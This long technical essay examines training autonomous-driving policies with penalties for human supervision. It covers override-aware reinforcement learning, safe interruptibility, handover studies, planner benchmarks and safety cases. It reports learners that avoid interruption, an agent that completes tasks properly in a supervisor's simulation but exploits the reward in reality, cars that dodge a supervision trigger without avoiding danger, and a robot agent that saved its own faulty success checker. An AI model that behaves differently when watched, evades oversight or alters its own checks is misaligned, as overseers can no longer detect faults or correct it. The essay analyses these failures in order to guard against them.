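This is a prediction for driving, and the closest evidence comes from software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw an AI coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. The study shows that overseers can be wrongly reassured, but it doesn't show that training teaches a policy to reassure them.

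### How algorithms respond to overrides

Some learning algorithms avoid human takeovers even without a penalty, and others ignore them. Langlois and Everitt explain the difference with a model they call the modified-action Markov decision process. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the car always carries out the action that the policy chose. Their model adds a function

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

which gives the probability that the car carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. If a safety driver always brakes in a tight gap, the probability of braking there is 1, whatever the policy chose. The reward depends only on the state and on the action the car carried out.

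Three of the algorithms they study estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. They differ in the next action they assume:

- Q-learning assumes the best available action, max Q(s′, a′).
- Virtual Sarsa assumes an action drawn from the policy, a′ ~ π.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action the car really took, a′ ~ P_A.

Suppose yielding is worth 6 points. Entering a tight gap is worth 10 if the car then accelerates through it, but only 2 if it brakes, and the safety driver nearly always makes it brake. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values entering the gap at 10 because accelerating is the best action there, so it keeps entering the gap and nearly always gets 2. Virtual Sarsa ends up doing the same. Empirical Sarsa values entering the gap at close to 2, so it learns to yield.

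The fourth method, an evolution strategy, tests whole policies and keeps those that score best. It doesn't rely on any assumption about the next action, so it adapts to overrides in whatever way raises the score.

Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which next action its update uses. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm learns on-policy (from its current policy's own actions) or off-policy, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, Q-learning is off-policy, and both ignore overrides.

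Langlois and Everitt tested this with a supervisor who runs the policy in simulation before any real attempt. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either, it can complete the task properly (0 points in simulation, 2 in reality) or exploit a flaw in the reward (1 point in simulation, 3 in reality). If the policy exploits the flaw in the supervisor's simulation, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent loses 3 points.

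| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes properly | Exploits | 3 |

The points exclude the one time in ten that the software switched the agent to the other task. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer the two lowest-scoring algorithms, because these fail openly and so show the supervisor that the reward is flawed. The highest-scoring algorithm corresponds to a car that yields in the test simulator but pushes in on real roads.

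The drawback of an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides is that, for the same reason, it does not account for damage the agent does to itself. In another task, the agent could drink whisky that made most of its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, while those trained with the other two algorithms avoided it.

The implications for the driving policies in earlier sections are less clear. TD3's critic uses the policy's own next action, so TD3 should behave much like virtual Sarsa. There is less evidence for PPO and TRPO, because the only policy-gradient method that Langlois and Everitt tried was REINFORCE, a simple early version. They tested it in a small additional experiment, where it behaved unlike the other four algorithms, and left the explanation to future work.

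The model does not apply to the learned cars in Hickert and colleagues' experiment. The supervisor controls the merging car, so nobody overrides the learned cars on the main road. Their reward includes the penalty as an ordinary term.

### When the reward charges for the override

The finding that Q-learning ignores overrides no longer holds when overrides are penalised. If the developer subtracts w points from the step that takes the car into the gap, Q-learning assigns that step a value of 10 − w, and the car yields once w exceeds 4. RLIF, the takeover-only method of Luo and colleagues, depends on this effect.

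The penalty must still outweigh the progress the car would make by entering the gap, even though it rarely gets to make that progress. Entering the gap usually earns 2 points and yielding earns 6, so any positive penalty weight looks sufficient. With Q-learning, however, a weight of 3 would leave the car entering the gap and the human braking every time.

The result also depends on which action the training record stores. If it stores the action the policy proposed instead of the one the car carried out, the override becomes part of the environment's response. "Accelerate" in the gap then leads to 2 points, and Q-learning learns to avoid the gap even without a penalty. Langlois and Everitt point out that developers can choose which action to store separately for each kind of override, provided the override depends only on what the policy would do in the current state.

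*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) takes the opposite approach to a supervision penalty, setting out conditions under which a learner neither avoids nor seeks interruption. In its example, a robot earns 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and a human then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner values the outdoor work more.

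Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and a modified Sarsa can avoid this bias. Their proof assumes that the task reward is correct and that interruptions are not part of the task. It also requires the learner to keep trying every action, so interruptions must sometimes fail to happen during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real car that is about to crash.

A supervision penalty deliberately makes the takeover part of the task, so these guarantees no longer apply. Nor does El Mhamdi and colleagues' version for several learners, which requires rewards that do not depend on interruptions. A developer can keep some of the benefit by penalising only takeovers prompted by a driving error. If the penalty also applied when a safety driver pulled over at the request of police, the car would learn to avoid streets where police are present.

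### Where the penalty does make driving safer

A trigger based on physical facts is much harder to mislead than a person or a neural network. In Hickert and colleagues' 2021 experiment, the learned cars kept their full-size reachable zones, so they could reduce supervision only by driving differently. When two cars can no longer reach the merge point within the same eight seconds, they are less likely to collide there, whether or not a supervisor is watching. This accounts for the fall from 50 dangerous merges to 30 in the audit.

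Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, offer a proof for a similar arrangement. A backup policy takes over when the learner proposes an action that is too much riskier than the backup's own. For the learner, the episode then ends with a reward of −1. If the rule for stepping in meets certain conditions, the trained policy satisfies

$$P_{\text{fail}}(\text{trained policy alone})\le P_{\text{fail}}(\text{backup policy})+\varepsilon$$

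Here P_fail is a discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state, and ε is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible score on the penalised task. The result covers driving with the backup switched off, so it is relevant to a company deciding whether to remove the supervisor.

However, the guarantee requires nearly optimal training. With γ = 0.99 and up to 1 point per step, scores can reach 100, and the trained policy must score within 0.001 points of the best possible to keep the added risk below 0.1 percentage points. Nobody could confirm that for a neural network in traffic. In experiments on simulated robot tasks, though, PPO trained with this penalty produced policies that ran safely without the backup.

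Work on safety filters, which correct a policy's dangerous actions automatically, also supports the penalty. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) subtracts the squared size of each correction from the reward. It argues that an optimal policy will then never propose an action that needs correcting, so all its actions will be safe. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that without such a penalty, 4 of 10 runs on a pole-balancing task never learned. In one of the failed runs, the filter had turned 55% of the possible actions into the same action, so the learner could not tell them apart. With the penalty, and a critic that scored the policy's own proposals, no run failed in this way.

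The filter must recognise every unsafe action before we can conclude that a policy needing no correction is safe. For merging, the penalty is therefore well justified when the danger is a collision at the merge point, the sensors are accurate and the rule assumes realistic acceleration. This justification does not cover delays for other drivers or a tired safety driver.

### Tests for missed needs

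The developer should first measure the trained policy with a second trigger that was not used in training. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, recommends a "protected success evaluation" that the learning system cannot alter. The survey describes a simulated robot agent that saved its own faulty success checker. The checker passed 699 later attempts, 91% of which had failed. That run ended with a 4.6% success rate, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs without the checker.

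The second trigger should measure something different from the first. A reachability rule with a longer horizon would still miss debris and reward a parked car. Hard braking by other drivers within 50 metres of the merge point is a better choice, because it shows when the policy has shifted burdens onto them. If requests fall by 58% but hard braking stays the same, the improvement is doubtful. A developer who repeatedly picks the policy that does best on the second trigger is in effect training on it, and then needs a third trigger.

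The developer can check whether cars are staying close to the threshold by plotting how far each car's reach falls short of the merge point. A cluster of cars with only a metre or two to spare would be a clear sign of this if the cluster was absent before training.

People should also review a random sample of the drives in which nobody helped. The audit has 980 such drives after training, 10 of them dangerous. A sample of 100 has about a one in three chance of missing all 10, while a sample of about 250 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers should not know which policy was driving. The coding study suggests giving them a specific question, such as whether the merge would still have been safe if the car behind had accelerated.

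To check whether supervisors are still paying attention, the developer can stage known hazards in a simulator after an hour of smooth driving and count how many the supervisors catch. Reviewing past drives cannot show this.

The developer then varies the penalty weight, training several policies at each value, including zero, and plots how often the cars requested help, how often they needed it as judged independently, how many needs they missed, and how much progress they made. Suppose that raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces requests from 30 to 20 per 1,000 merges, while needs stay at 30. The higher weight has then caused ten missed needs per 1,000 merges without making the driving safer. The developer should repeat these tests whenever the network gets larger, because the cars in Pan and colleagues' experiment changed their behaviour abruptly.

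Finally, the company should count all the human work, not just takeovers. Luo and colleagues argue in their survey that total oversight can rise even as takeovers fall, because people may spend more time on corrections, labels, audits and approvals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. For the two systems to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one's work and 29.6% of the other's.

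In the audit example, if supervising a merge takes one minute, training reduces supervision from 48 minutes to 20 per 1,000 merges. Reviewing 250 unassisted merges at a minute each adds 250 minutes, raising the total for those 1,000 merges to 270 minutes. The time saved on supervision equals the time spent on review after about 9,000 merges, provided the company does not change the policy before then and have to repeat the review.

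## Comparing learned policies with hand-designed controllers

Auditing a learned policy takes a lot of human time, so a developer should first find out whether a few hand-written rules would reduce supervision as much as the policy would. Engineers have long written such rules for following traffic, changing lanes and handing control to a driver.

### How the rules work

The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce the kinds of congestion they had observed on German freeways. In its usual form,

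$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT_{\text{gap}}+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, a its maximum acceleration, b a comfortable rate of braking, and s the gap to the car in front. The first fraction reduces the acceleration as the car nears its desired speed. The second makes the car brake when the gap is much shorter than the desired gap, s\*. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a set time T_gap, and an allowance for closing on the car in front at a speed Δv.

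Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph (22.35 m/s) is 60 metres behind another car and has a desired speed of 30 m/s, with a = 1, b = 2, s₀ = 2 metres and T_gap = 1.5 seconds. If the car in front is travelling at the same speed, the desired gap is about 36 metres and the following car accelerates gently, at 0.34 m/s². If the car in front is 5 m/s slower, the desired gap grows to 75 metres and the following car brakes at 0.87 m/s².

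The model does not account for cars on a ramp, so a main-road car controlled by it never makes room for a merging car. In their 2024 California study, Hickert and colleagues added a rule: a cooperative car changes lane for a merging car if there is space, and otherwise drives as before. They count cooperation as the best option in seven of nine scenarios, based on the largest number of supervisors needed at once, though in two of those seven it ties with cars that only share their plans. But in San Bernardino County, with half the vehicles automated, the rule raised that peak from 27 supervisors to 33.

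Ugurlu's *Reinforcement Learning for Switching of Semiautomated Vehicles Under Uncomfortable Driving Situations* describes a decision tree that handles the handover between driver and vehicle for events such as a traffic jam during manual driving. If there is no such event, or the automation is about to leave the conditions it can handle, the tree does nothing. Otherwise it suggests switching, and repeats the suggestion if the driver does not respond. It makes the switch if the driver accepts and drops the suggestion if the driver refuses.

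### Two handover studies from Delft

Two student projects at TU Delft compared trees like this with reinforcement learning and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, Bakos simulated a car whose automation sometimes becomes unfit to drive. At each step, the software can do nothing, suggest or enforce a switch of control to the driver or the automation, or make an emergency stop. Each step with an unfit driver or unfit automation in control carries a 10% chance of an accident. Bakos trained two versions of a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and tested each policy on 5,000 episodes.

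| | Decision tree | DQN with extensions | Basic DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in an accident | 1.3% | 2.6% | 17.9% |
| Episodes that ran to the end | 17.6% | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| Emergency stops that were justified | 100% | 57% | 81% |
| Handovers to the human with the human's approval | 100% | 58% | 22% |

The better network kept its accident rate fairly low mainly by stopping the car. Nearly all its episodes ended early without an accident, presumably in an emergency stop, and 43% of its stops were unjustified.

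Bakos concludes that a DQN with a reward chosen by intuition cannot learn a suitable policy, but the study's own evidence suggests that the reward was not the problem. The tree, which was the better policy, also collected more reward than the networks. The reward therefore ranked them correctly, and the networks must have failed to find behaviour that would have earned them more reward. The reward would have been at fault if the networks had collected more reward than the tree while crashing more often.

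Bakos suspects that the rewards depended on rare combinations of events, which fits how the simulator works. A distracted driver needs five or ten steps to get ready, and the wait shortens only when the software suggests a handover. If each suggestion shortens the wait by one step and an emergency stop ends the episode, a network that picks actions at random makes five suggestions before its first stop in only one of 32 episodes, and ten in about one of 1,000. More than 200 attempts with different reward set-ups did not solve this problem.

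Ugurlu's task was easier to learn. It had three actions and no emergency stop, and training worked best with a discount factor of 0.1, so rewards beyond the next step counted for almost nothing. The DQN resolved uncomfortable situations in 1.11 steps on average, against 2.11 for the tree, and its decision efficiency was 92%, against 68%. Their average rewards were almost identical, at 5.10 and 5.11. The tree's time follows from its rules. A driver who fails to respond one time in ten needs 1.11 suggestions on average, and the switch takes one more step. The DQN was faster by exactly that one step. Ugurlu does not explain how, so the gain could just as easily come from bypassing the driver's approval as from better judgement.

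Another algorithm in the same study, A2C, made the fewest unsafe switches because it rarely switched at all.

### Smoothing traffic on a ring road

Researchers have compared learned and hand-designed controllers for longer on a different problem, the stop-and-go waves that human drivers create on crowded roads. An automated car can damp a wave by keeping a steadier speed than the cars around it. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) studies hand-designed controllers for this purpose and cites field experiments from 2018 in which automated vehicles dissipated the waves.

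Hickert and colleagues ran their merging experiment in Flow, a framework for training these controllers in simulation. They cite a Flow result in which cars with learned controllers made up 5% to 10% of traffic and raised the average speed of all vehicles by up to 57% in idealised settings. That gain is relative to human driving, so it does not show that learned controllers outperform good hand-designed ones. Flow's developers compared the two on a single-lane ring and reported that a small neural network outperformed the model-based controllers known at the time.

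*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a controller, trained on recorded traffic, for a stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The controller saved over 15% of fuel in large stop-and-go waves, but this is a numerical result, not a road measurement.

### What the driving benchmarks show

The largest comparisons use nuPlan, which scores each short simulated drive from 0 to 100. A serious failure, such as a collision that is the car's fault, usually reduces that drive's score to zero. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or react by following the IDM.

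PDM-Closed is the strongest well-known rule-based planner. It runs the IDM with five target speeds at three positions across the lane, simulates the 15 resulting plans and picks the one with the best score (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026, *Mosaic*). The table combines the *Mosaic* results on 1,118 scenarios with those from *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026).

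| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Look's best planner on this test | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned from human driving | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | Not reported | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | Rules and learning combined | 95.6 | 94.2 |

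Rules still beat pure imitation here, but reinforcement learning has caught up. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, reports an average of 93.0 for a policy trained with PPO, across six settings (three sets of scenarios, each with both kinds of traffic). PDM-Closed has published scores in five of those settings, and even a perfect 100 in the sixth would bring its average to only about 86. However, one of the three sets consists of scenarios chosen because PDM-Closed does badly in them. Rule-based planners are improving too, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports a new one that does significantly better than PDM-Closed.

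The result also depends on how the other cars are controlled. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM traffic with cars controlled by a model trained on human driving. In the hard scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. In randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, at 90.6 against 88.5. The new traffic is probably more realistic, since the recorded human driver scores 86 in it on the hard scenarios and only 69 among IDM cars. But the traffic model belongs to the same family as Diffusion Planner, which may help that planner. The test included no policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of *DriveZero*'s score depends on training among IDM-style cars.

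Look removed a different advantage, which is that nuPlan gives every planner perfect information about nearby objects and a detailed map. Look took UniAD, a system that learned to drive from camera images and human driving logs, kept its perception and replaced only its planner. The best of 16 textbook planners raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. Picking the best of 16 exaggerates the gain, but if all 16 had been equal to UniAD's planner, chance would have put the best only about 3 points ahead. The textbook planner finished the route in 31 of the 182 drives in which UniAD's planner hit a car.

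The textbook planner gained nothing against cars that steered straight at it, because UniAD did not predict that they would turn. Written rules also do not prevent a car from driving too slowly. After tuning, one family of Look's planners barely accelerated and completed little of the route.

None of these benchmarks counts human help, so a planner that leads on nuPlan could still need more supervision than its rivals.

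### A fair test for the merging study

Hickert and colleagues (2021) compared their learned cars with connected cars that followed the IDM. The connected cars shared their plans, which shortened their reachable zones. The learned cars reduced supervision more, even though their zones were full-size.

| Main-road cars | Full-size reachable zones | Zones shortened by sharing plans |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, no cooperation | Not in this comparison | Tested |
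| Written rule that opens gaps | Not tested | Not tested |
| Learned policy | Tested | Not tested |

The two tested groups differ in communication, cooperation and learning. Communication favoured the connected cars, so it cannot explain why the learned cars did better. Cooperation could explain it, and may not require learning. Finding out would require testing the case in the middle row of the table.

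A plausible rule for that row changes a single number in the IDM. With the settings used above, raising T_gap from 1.5 seconds to about 11 makes a car settle roughly 300 metres behind the car in front at 50 mph. A full-size reachable zone covers 211 metres of that gap and leaves about 89 metres out of reach, so five such cars would leave the merge point free about 14% of the time on the experiment's 3,200-metre ring. If they also shared their plans, it would be free about 24% of the time. A learned policy might still do better by opening a gap only when a car is coming down the ramp, but a slightly longer rule could also do that.

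A fair test would give both controllers the same observations, including whether a car is on the ramp, and the same form of communication. It would use the same supervision trigger for both, plus a second trigger that neither designer had used for tuning.

If the learned policy gets a million simulated steps for each of several penalty weights, the rule should get a search of similar size over T_gap, its minimum speed and the distance at which it starts to make room. Look set a good example by tuning the textbook planners with random search on separate training scenes, using none of HUGSIM's scenarios. After tuning, every controller should be tested in the same simulated traffic. The learned policy also needs several training seeds, as in the merging study, because a single good run may be due to luck. Neither Delft project reports results over several seeds.

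Comparisons should plot progress against supervision time for many settings of each controller, because the ranking under a single combined score can depend on how heavily supervision is weighted. Suppose the rule keeps traffic at 96% of full speed with supervision 12% of the time, and the learned policy manages 92% with supervision 6% of the time. If the score is speed minus w times supervision, the rule scores higher when w is below 0.67, and the learned policy scores higher when w is above it. But if some setting of the rule reached 93% of full speed with 5% supervision, it would beat this learned policy at any weight. Comparisons should also report collisions and cases where a controller needed help but didn't get it, since a controller can increase progress and reduce supervision by driving dangerously.

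If the two curves are close, the rule is the better choice. An engineer can read that a car keeps an 11-second gap, work out how it will behave in heavy traffic and correct that behaviour by changing one number. Rules are weakest in situations the designer did not foresee or when the inputs are unreliable. Bakos expects the decision tree to fail badly once its observations contain noise, although the study did not test this.

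The case for learning is that it can produce cooperation nobody specified, as when the cars in the merging study learned to make room without being told how. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that learned by driving among copies of themselves, with no human data, and negotiated junctions without collisions. They also exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A car that relies on others in this way could need more supervision among human drivers than it did in training.

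### Learning inside a written limit

Many developers now combine the two. In Mosaic, PDM-Closed and a planner trained on human driving each propose a plan. A hand-written check rejects any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming other cars keep their current velocity. Mosaic then scores the remaining plans and follows the better one, or brakes hard if none remains.

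Le Large and colleagues separated the effect of the safety check from that of combining two planners. Each planner caused 25 at-fault collisions with its original check. With a stricter shared check, one caused 17, the other 15, and the combination 16. Without any check, the combination caused 40. The hand-written check therefore accounts for the safety gain, while choosing between the two planners improves the driving score. Ten of the combination's 16 collisions with the stricter check were artefacts of the benchmark that no planner could have avoided.

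PE-RLHF, Huang and colleagues' method for learning from takeovers, likewise keeps a physics-based controller as a fallback. For merging, a developer could let the learned policy choose only T_gap, between 1.5 and 11 seconds, and leave acceleration and braking to the IDM. The policy could then decide when to make room and how much, but it could not stop on an empty road to avoid triggering supervision.

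## Making the safety case for a policy trained this way

Restricting a learned policy to controlling one setting, such as the gap the car leaves, makes its behaviour easier to predict. A company that wants to put the policy on public roads still has to show that the car is safe enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

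### Claims, evidence and rewards

A safety case starts from a claim limited to stated operating conditions, for example that a car has no more than three collisions per million merges in free-flowing traffic on a dry highway. The developer then argues that this claim follows from smaller ones and supplies evidence for each.

A safety case has to establish what the trained policy does, which the reward alone does not show. Subtracting 10,000 points for a collision encourages the policy to avoid collisions, but the size of the penalty is no evidence of how often it collides. A high score is weak evidence of safety, since a policy can also raise its score by getting less human help than it needs.

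The best-known standard for these safety cases is UL 4600, published as UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It sets goals and leaves the design to the developer. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* reports an example from a talk by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which the argument that a car will avoid pedestrians rests on two actions, "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and "stop if can't maneuver". Because the first action covers only detected pedestrians, the argument needs a further claim about those the car fails to detect. The standard's scope text describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

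UL 4600 is a poor fit for the merging scheme of Hickert and colleagues because it assumes that no human drives or supervises in normal operation, whereas their remote supervisors would take control of thousands of merges a day. Remote assistance seems to fit better, because the vehicle does all the driving. Waymo, whose remote staff only advise, says in its 2023 paper on its approach, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, that a company should justify its acceptance criteria as well as show that the vehicle meets them. A falling rate of requests for help would be hard to justify as a criterion.

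California's rules address remote assistance directly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, defines a safety case in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. For driverless vehicles, the company must describe what triggers remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, what data they receive and how they are trained. It must also give the average and maximum delays on the communication link. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, commenters objected that the DMV's definition of a safety case goes further than UL 4600's, and the DMV rejected the objection.

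### A small case for a merging car

Suppose the top claim is the one above, that a car that calls a remote supervisor when the reachability rule requires one will have at most three collisions per million merges. The claim's operating conditions must match those of the evidence. Hickert and colleagues exclude ramps where congestion routinely builds up around the merge point, so a case that relies on their analysis must exclude them too.

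| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of the supervision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger catches dangerous merges | Independent review of merges that nobody supervised, and checks on the sensors | Weakens it if the policy can avoid the trigger without avoiding the danger |
| A supervisor is free | Requests in the busiest hour, including those that arrive together | Improves it if requests also fall at busy times |
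| The link is fast enough | The longest delays at each ramp, and how often the connection drops | Leaves it alone |
| The human can recover the situation | Staged merges with real supervisors, including some late in a shift | Probably weakens it, because people get less practice and the remaining merges are harder |
| The policy behaves acceptably without help | Simulated and closed-course merges in which nobody answers | Improves it if the policy leaves more room, but weakens it if the policy only stays outside the trigger |

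These sub-claims need numbers before they can support the top claim. Let N be the share of merges that are dangerous, f the probability that help fails in a dangerous merge, and q the probability that a dangerous merge without effective help ends in a collision. If harmless merges never end in a collision and successful help always prevents one, the collision rate is

$$P=N f q,\qquad f=1-(1-m)(1-b)(1-l)(1-u)$$

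Here m is the chance that the trigger misses the danger, b the chance that every supervisor is busy, l the chance that the link is too slow, and u the chance that the human cannot recover the situation. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having worked.

With N at 5% and q at 10%, the claim requires f to be at most 0.0006, so the trigger, the staffing, the link and the human can together fail in only 6 of every 10,000 dangerous merges. A supervisor who fails to recover one dangerous merge in 100 fails more than 16 times as often as that. Even if everything else worked perfectly, q would have to be 0.6% or lower to meet the claim with such a supervisor, which means the car would have to get through at least 99.4% of its dangerous merges without a collision when nobody helps. The safety case therefore depends mainly on the policy's own driving, even though a human is on call.

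A supervision penalty that cuts N from 5% to 3% lowers the collision rate by 40% if nothing else changes. But m can rise at the same time, and of the items in the table, only an audit for missed needs would detect that rise.

Supervisors' success rate can also fall even if their skill doesn't change. Suppose they recover 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. Before training with the penalty, they handle 40 easy cases and 8 hard ones, and recover about 96% of them. If training removes 28 of the easy cases, the success rate drops to about 91%. But the expected number of failures also falls, from 2.0 to 1.7, so the developer should report the number of failures alongside the success rate.

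The link's average delay can hide the rare merges with long delays. If the link takes 0.1 seconds in 999 merges and freezes for four seconds in the next, the average is only about 0.104 seconds. A car at 50 mph travels 89 metres during the freeze, and one freeze per 1,000 dangerous merges exceeds the whole allowance for f.

### What a million clean merges can support

Suppose a car fails with probability p on each merge, and the merges are independent. The chance of n merges without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

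$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A million merges without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most three in a million. They do not support a rate of one in a million, because a car with that rate would complete a million merges without a failure 37% of the time, and somewhat worse cars could plausibly do so too. With one failure in n merges, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 1.6 million merges to support the claim of three in a million.

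Even at three failures per million merges, the roughly 23,000 supervised merges a day in the Los Angeles example would produce about one failure every two weeks.

The merges also have to be independent and typical of the stated conditions. If they come in groups of 100 that share a ramp, an hour and the weather, and all the merges in a group would succeed or fail together, a million merges count as 10,000 trials and the limit becomes three in 10,000. If they all took place in dry weather, they can't support a claim about merging in rain.

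Clean merges with a supervisor on call are evidence about the car and the supervisor together. The fifth sub-claim requires evidence from merges in which nobody helps, but a company cannot responsibly attempt dangerous merges on a public road without a supervisor ready to step in. A simulator can supply millions of unassisted merges, but the safety case then needs evidence that simulated drivers react as real ones do.

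California's mileage requirements are small by this standard. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 miles for light vehicles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. If a system completes the driverless miles without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate is one per 16,700 miles. US drivers average roughly half a million miles between police-reported crashes. The requirement can therefore screen out a bad system, but the mileage is too low to show that a system drives as well as people do.

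### Why retraining weakens the evidence

The million merges are evidence about the policy that drove them. Suppose a retrained policy behaves identically to the old one in 99.9% of merges, and nobody has tested it in the other 0.1%. In the worst case it fails in all of those, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 to about 1,003 per million merges.

The worst case is unlikely, but the developer needs evidence to rule it out. By replaying recorded merges, the developer can measure how often the two policies choose different actions, but not what happens next, because recorded traffic does not react to the car. Retraining with a higher supervision penalty is particularly awkward because it is meant to change what the car does in the merges that used to need help, so the changes are concentrated where the old evidence mattered most.

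California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes a safety case as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout the system's life. When a company changes its operating parameters, the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an updated case and, for most light vehicles, at least 25,000 more test miles. According to Covington, the changes that require a permit modification range from the level of automation to the days of operation. Even if the mileage rule applies to a retrained policy, 25,000 miles without a failure would support only a claim that the policy fails at most once per 8,300 miles.

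### Guarantees built into the vehicle

Hickert and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning cannot be trusted in safety-critical settings because it lacks the convergence guarantees of older methods, and they propose a human supervisor as the solution. Engineers can also surround the policy with software whose behaviour they can prove, and the proof holds whatever the policy has learned.

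A verified fallback controller is a simple controller that takes over while it can still keep the car safe. Suppose a car on the ramp travels at 15 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s². It needs 37.5 metres to stop, plus 7.5 metres if the brakes take half a second to respond. If the fallback takes over whenever 45 metres of ramp remain and no gap is available, the car will stop by the end of the ramp. This proof assumes that the brakes achieve 3 m/s², that the car knows its position and that the ramp ahead is empty. It no longer applies once the car enters the highway lane, where an emergency stop can cause a collision from behind.

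Responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, covers distances between moving cars. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at up to b_max while the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder. If both cars travel at 50 mph, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the required gap is about 51 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², the required gap is about 75 metres, so a car that kept a 51-metre gap would be 24 metres too close.

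RSS aims to ensure that a car does not *cause* a collision, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. When an automated car merges, the driver behind it is often human, and the guarantee then depends on that driver responding within the time RSS assumes.

A safety filter, which corrects the policy's dangerous actions, often uses a barrier function B that is positive while the car is safe. It then allows an action only if

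$$B(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,B(s_t)$$

with κ between 0 and 1. Suppose B is the gap to the car in front minus the RSS minimum. If B is 20 metres and κ is 0.1, the next action can reduce it to 18 metres but no further. The margin can keep shrinking, but it never becomes negative. This requires an accurate prediction of the next state and at least one permissible action in every state. A car between a stationary vehicle and a truck that is closing fast from behind may have none.

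With any of the three guarantees, the developer can measure how often the assumptions fail, for instance how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², instead of counting the policy's crashes. Much of that evidence can come from ordinary traffic, and it stays useful after retraining, although a new policy may take the car into situations where the assumptions fail more often. None of the three can protect the car from something its sensors miss.

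### Takeover counts and what replaced them

California used to require companies to report disengagements, including takeovers by safety drivers. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announces an annual report that covers more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. The DMV has now dropped the requirement, although supporters could argue that takeovers are far more common than crashes and so provide evidence sooner. According to the DMV's statement of reasons, disengagement reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The count also improves whenever safety drivers intervene less, whether or not the car needs less help.

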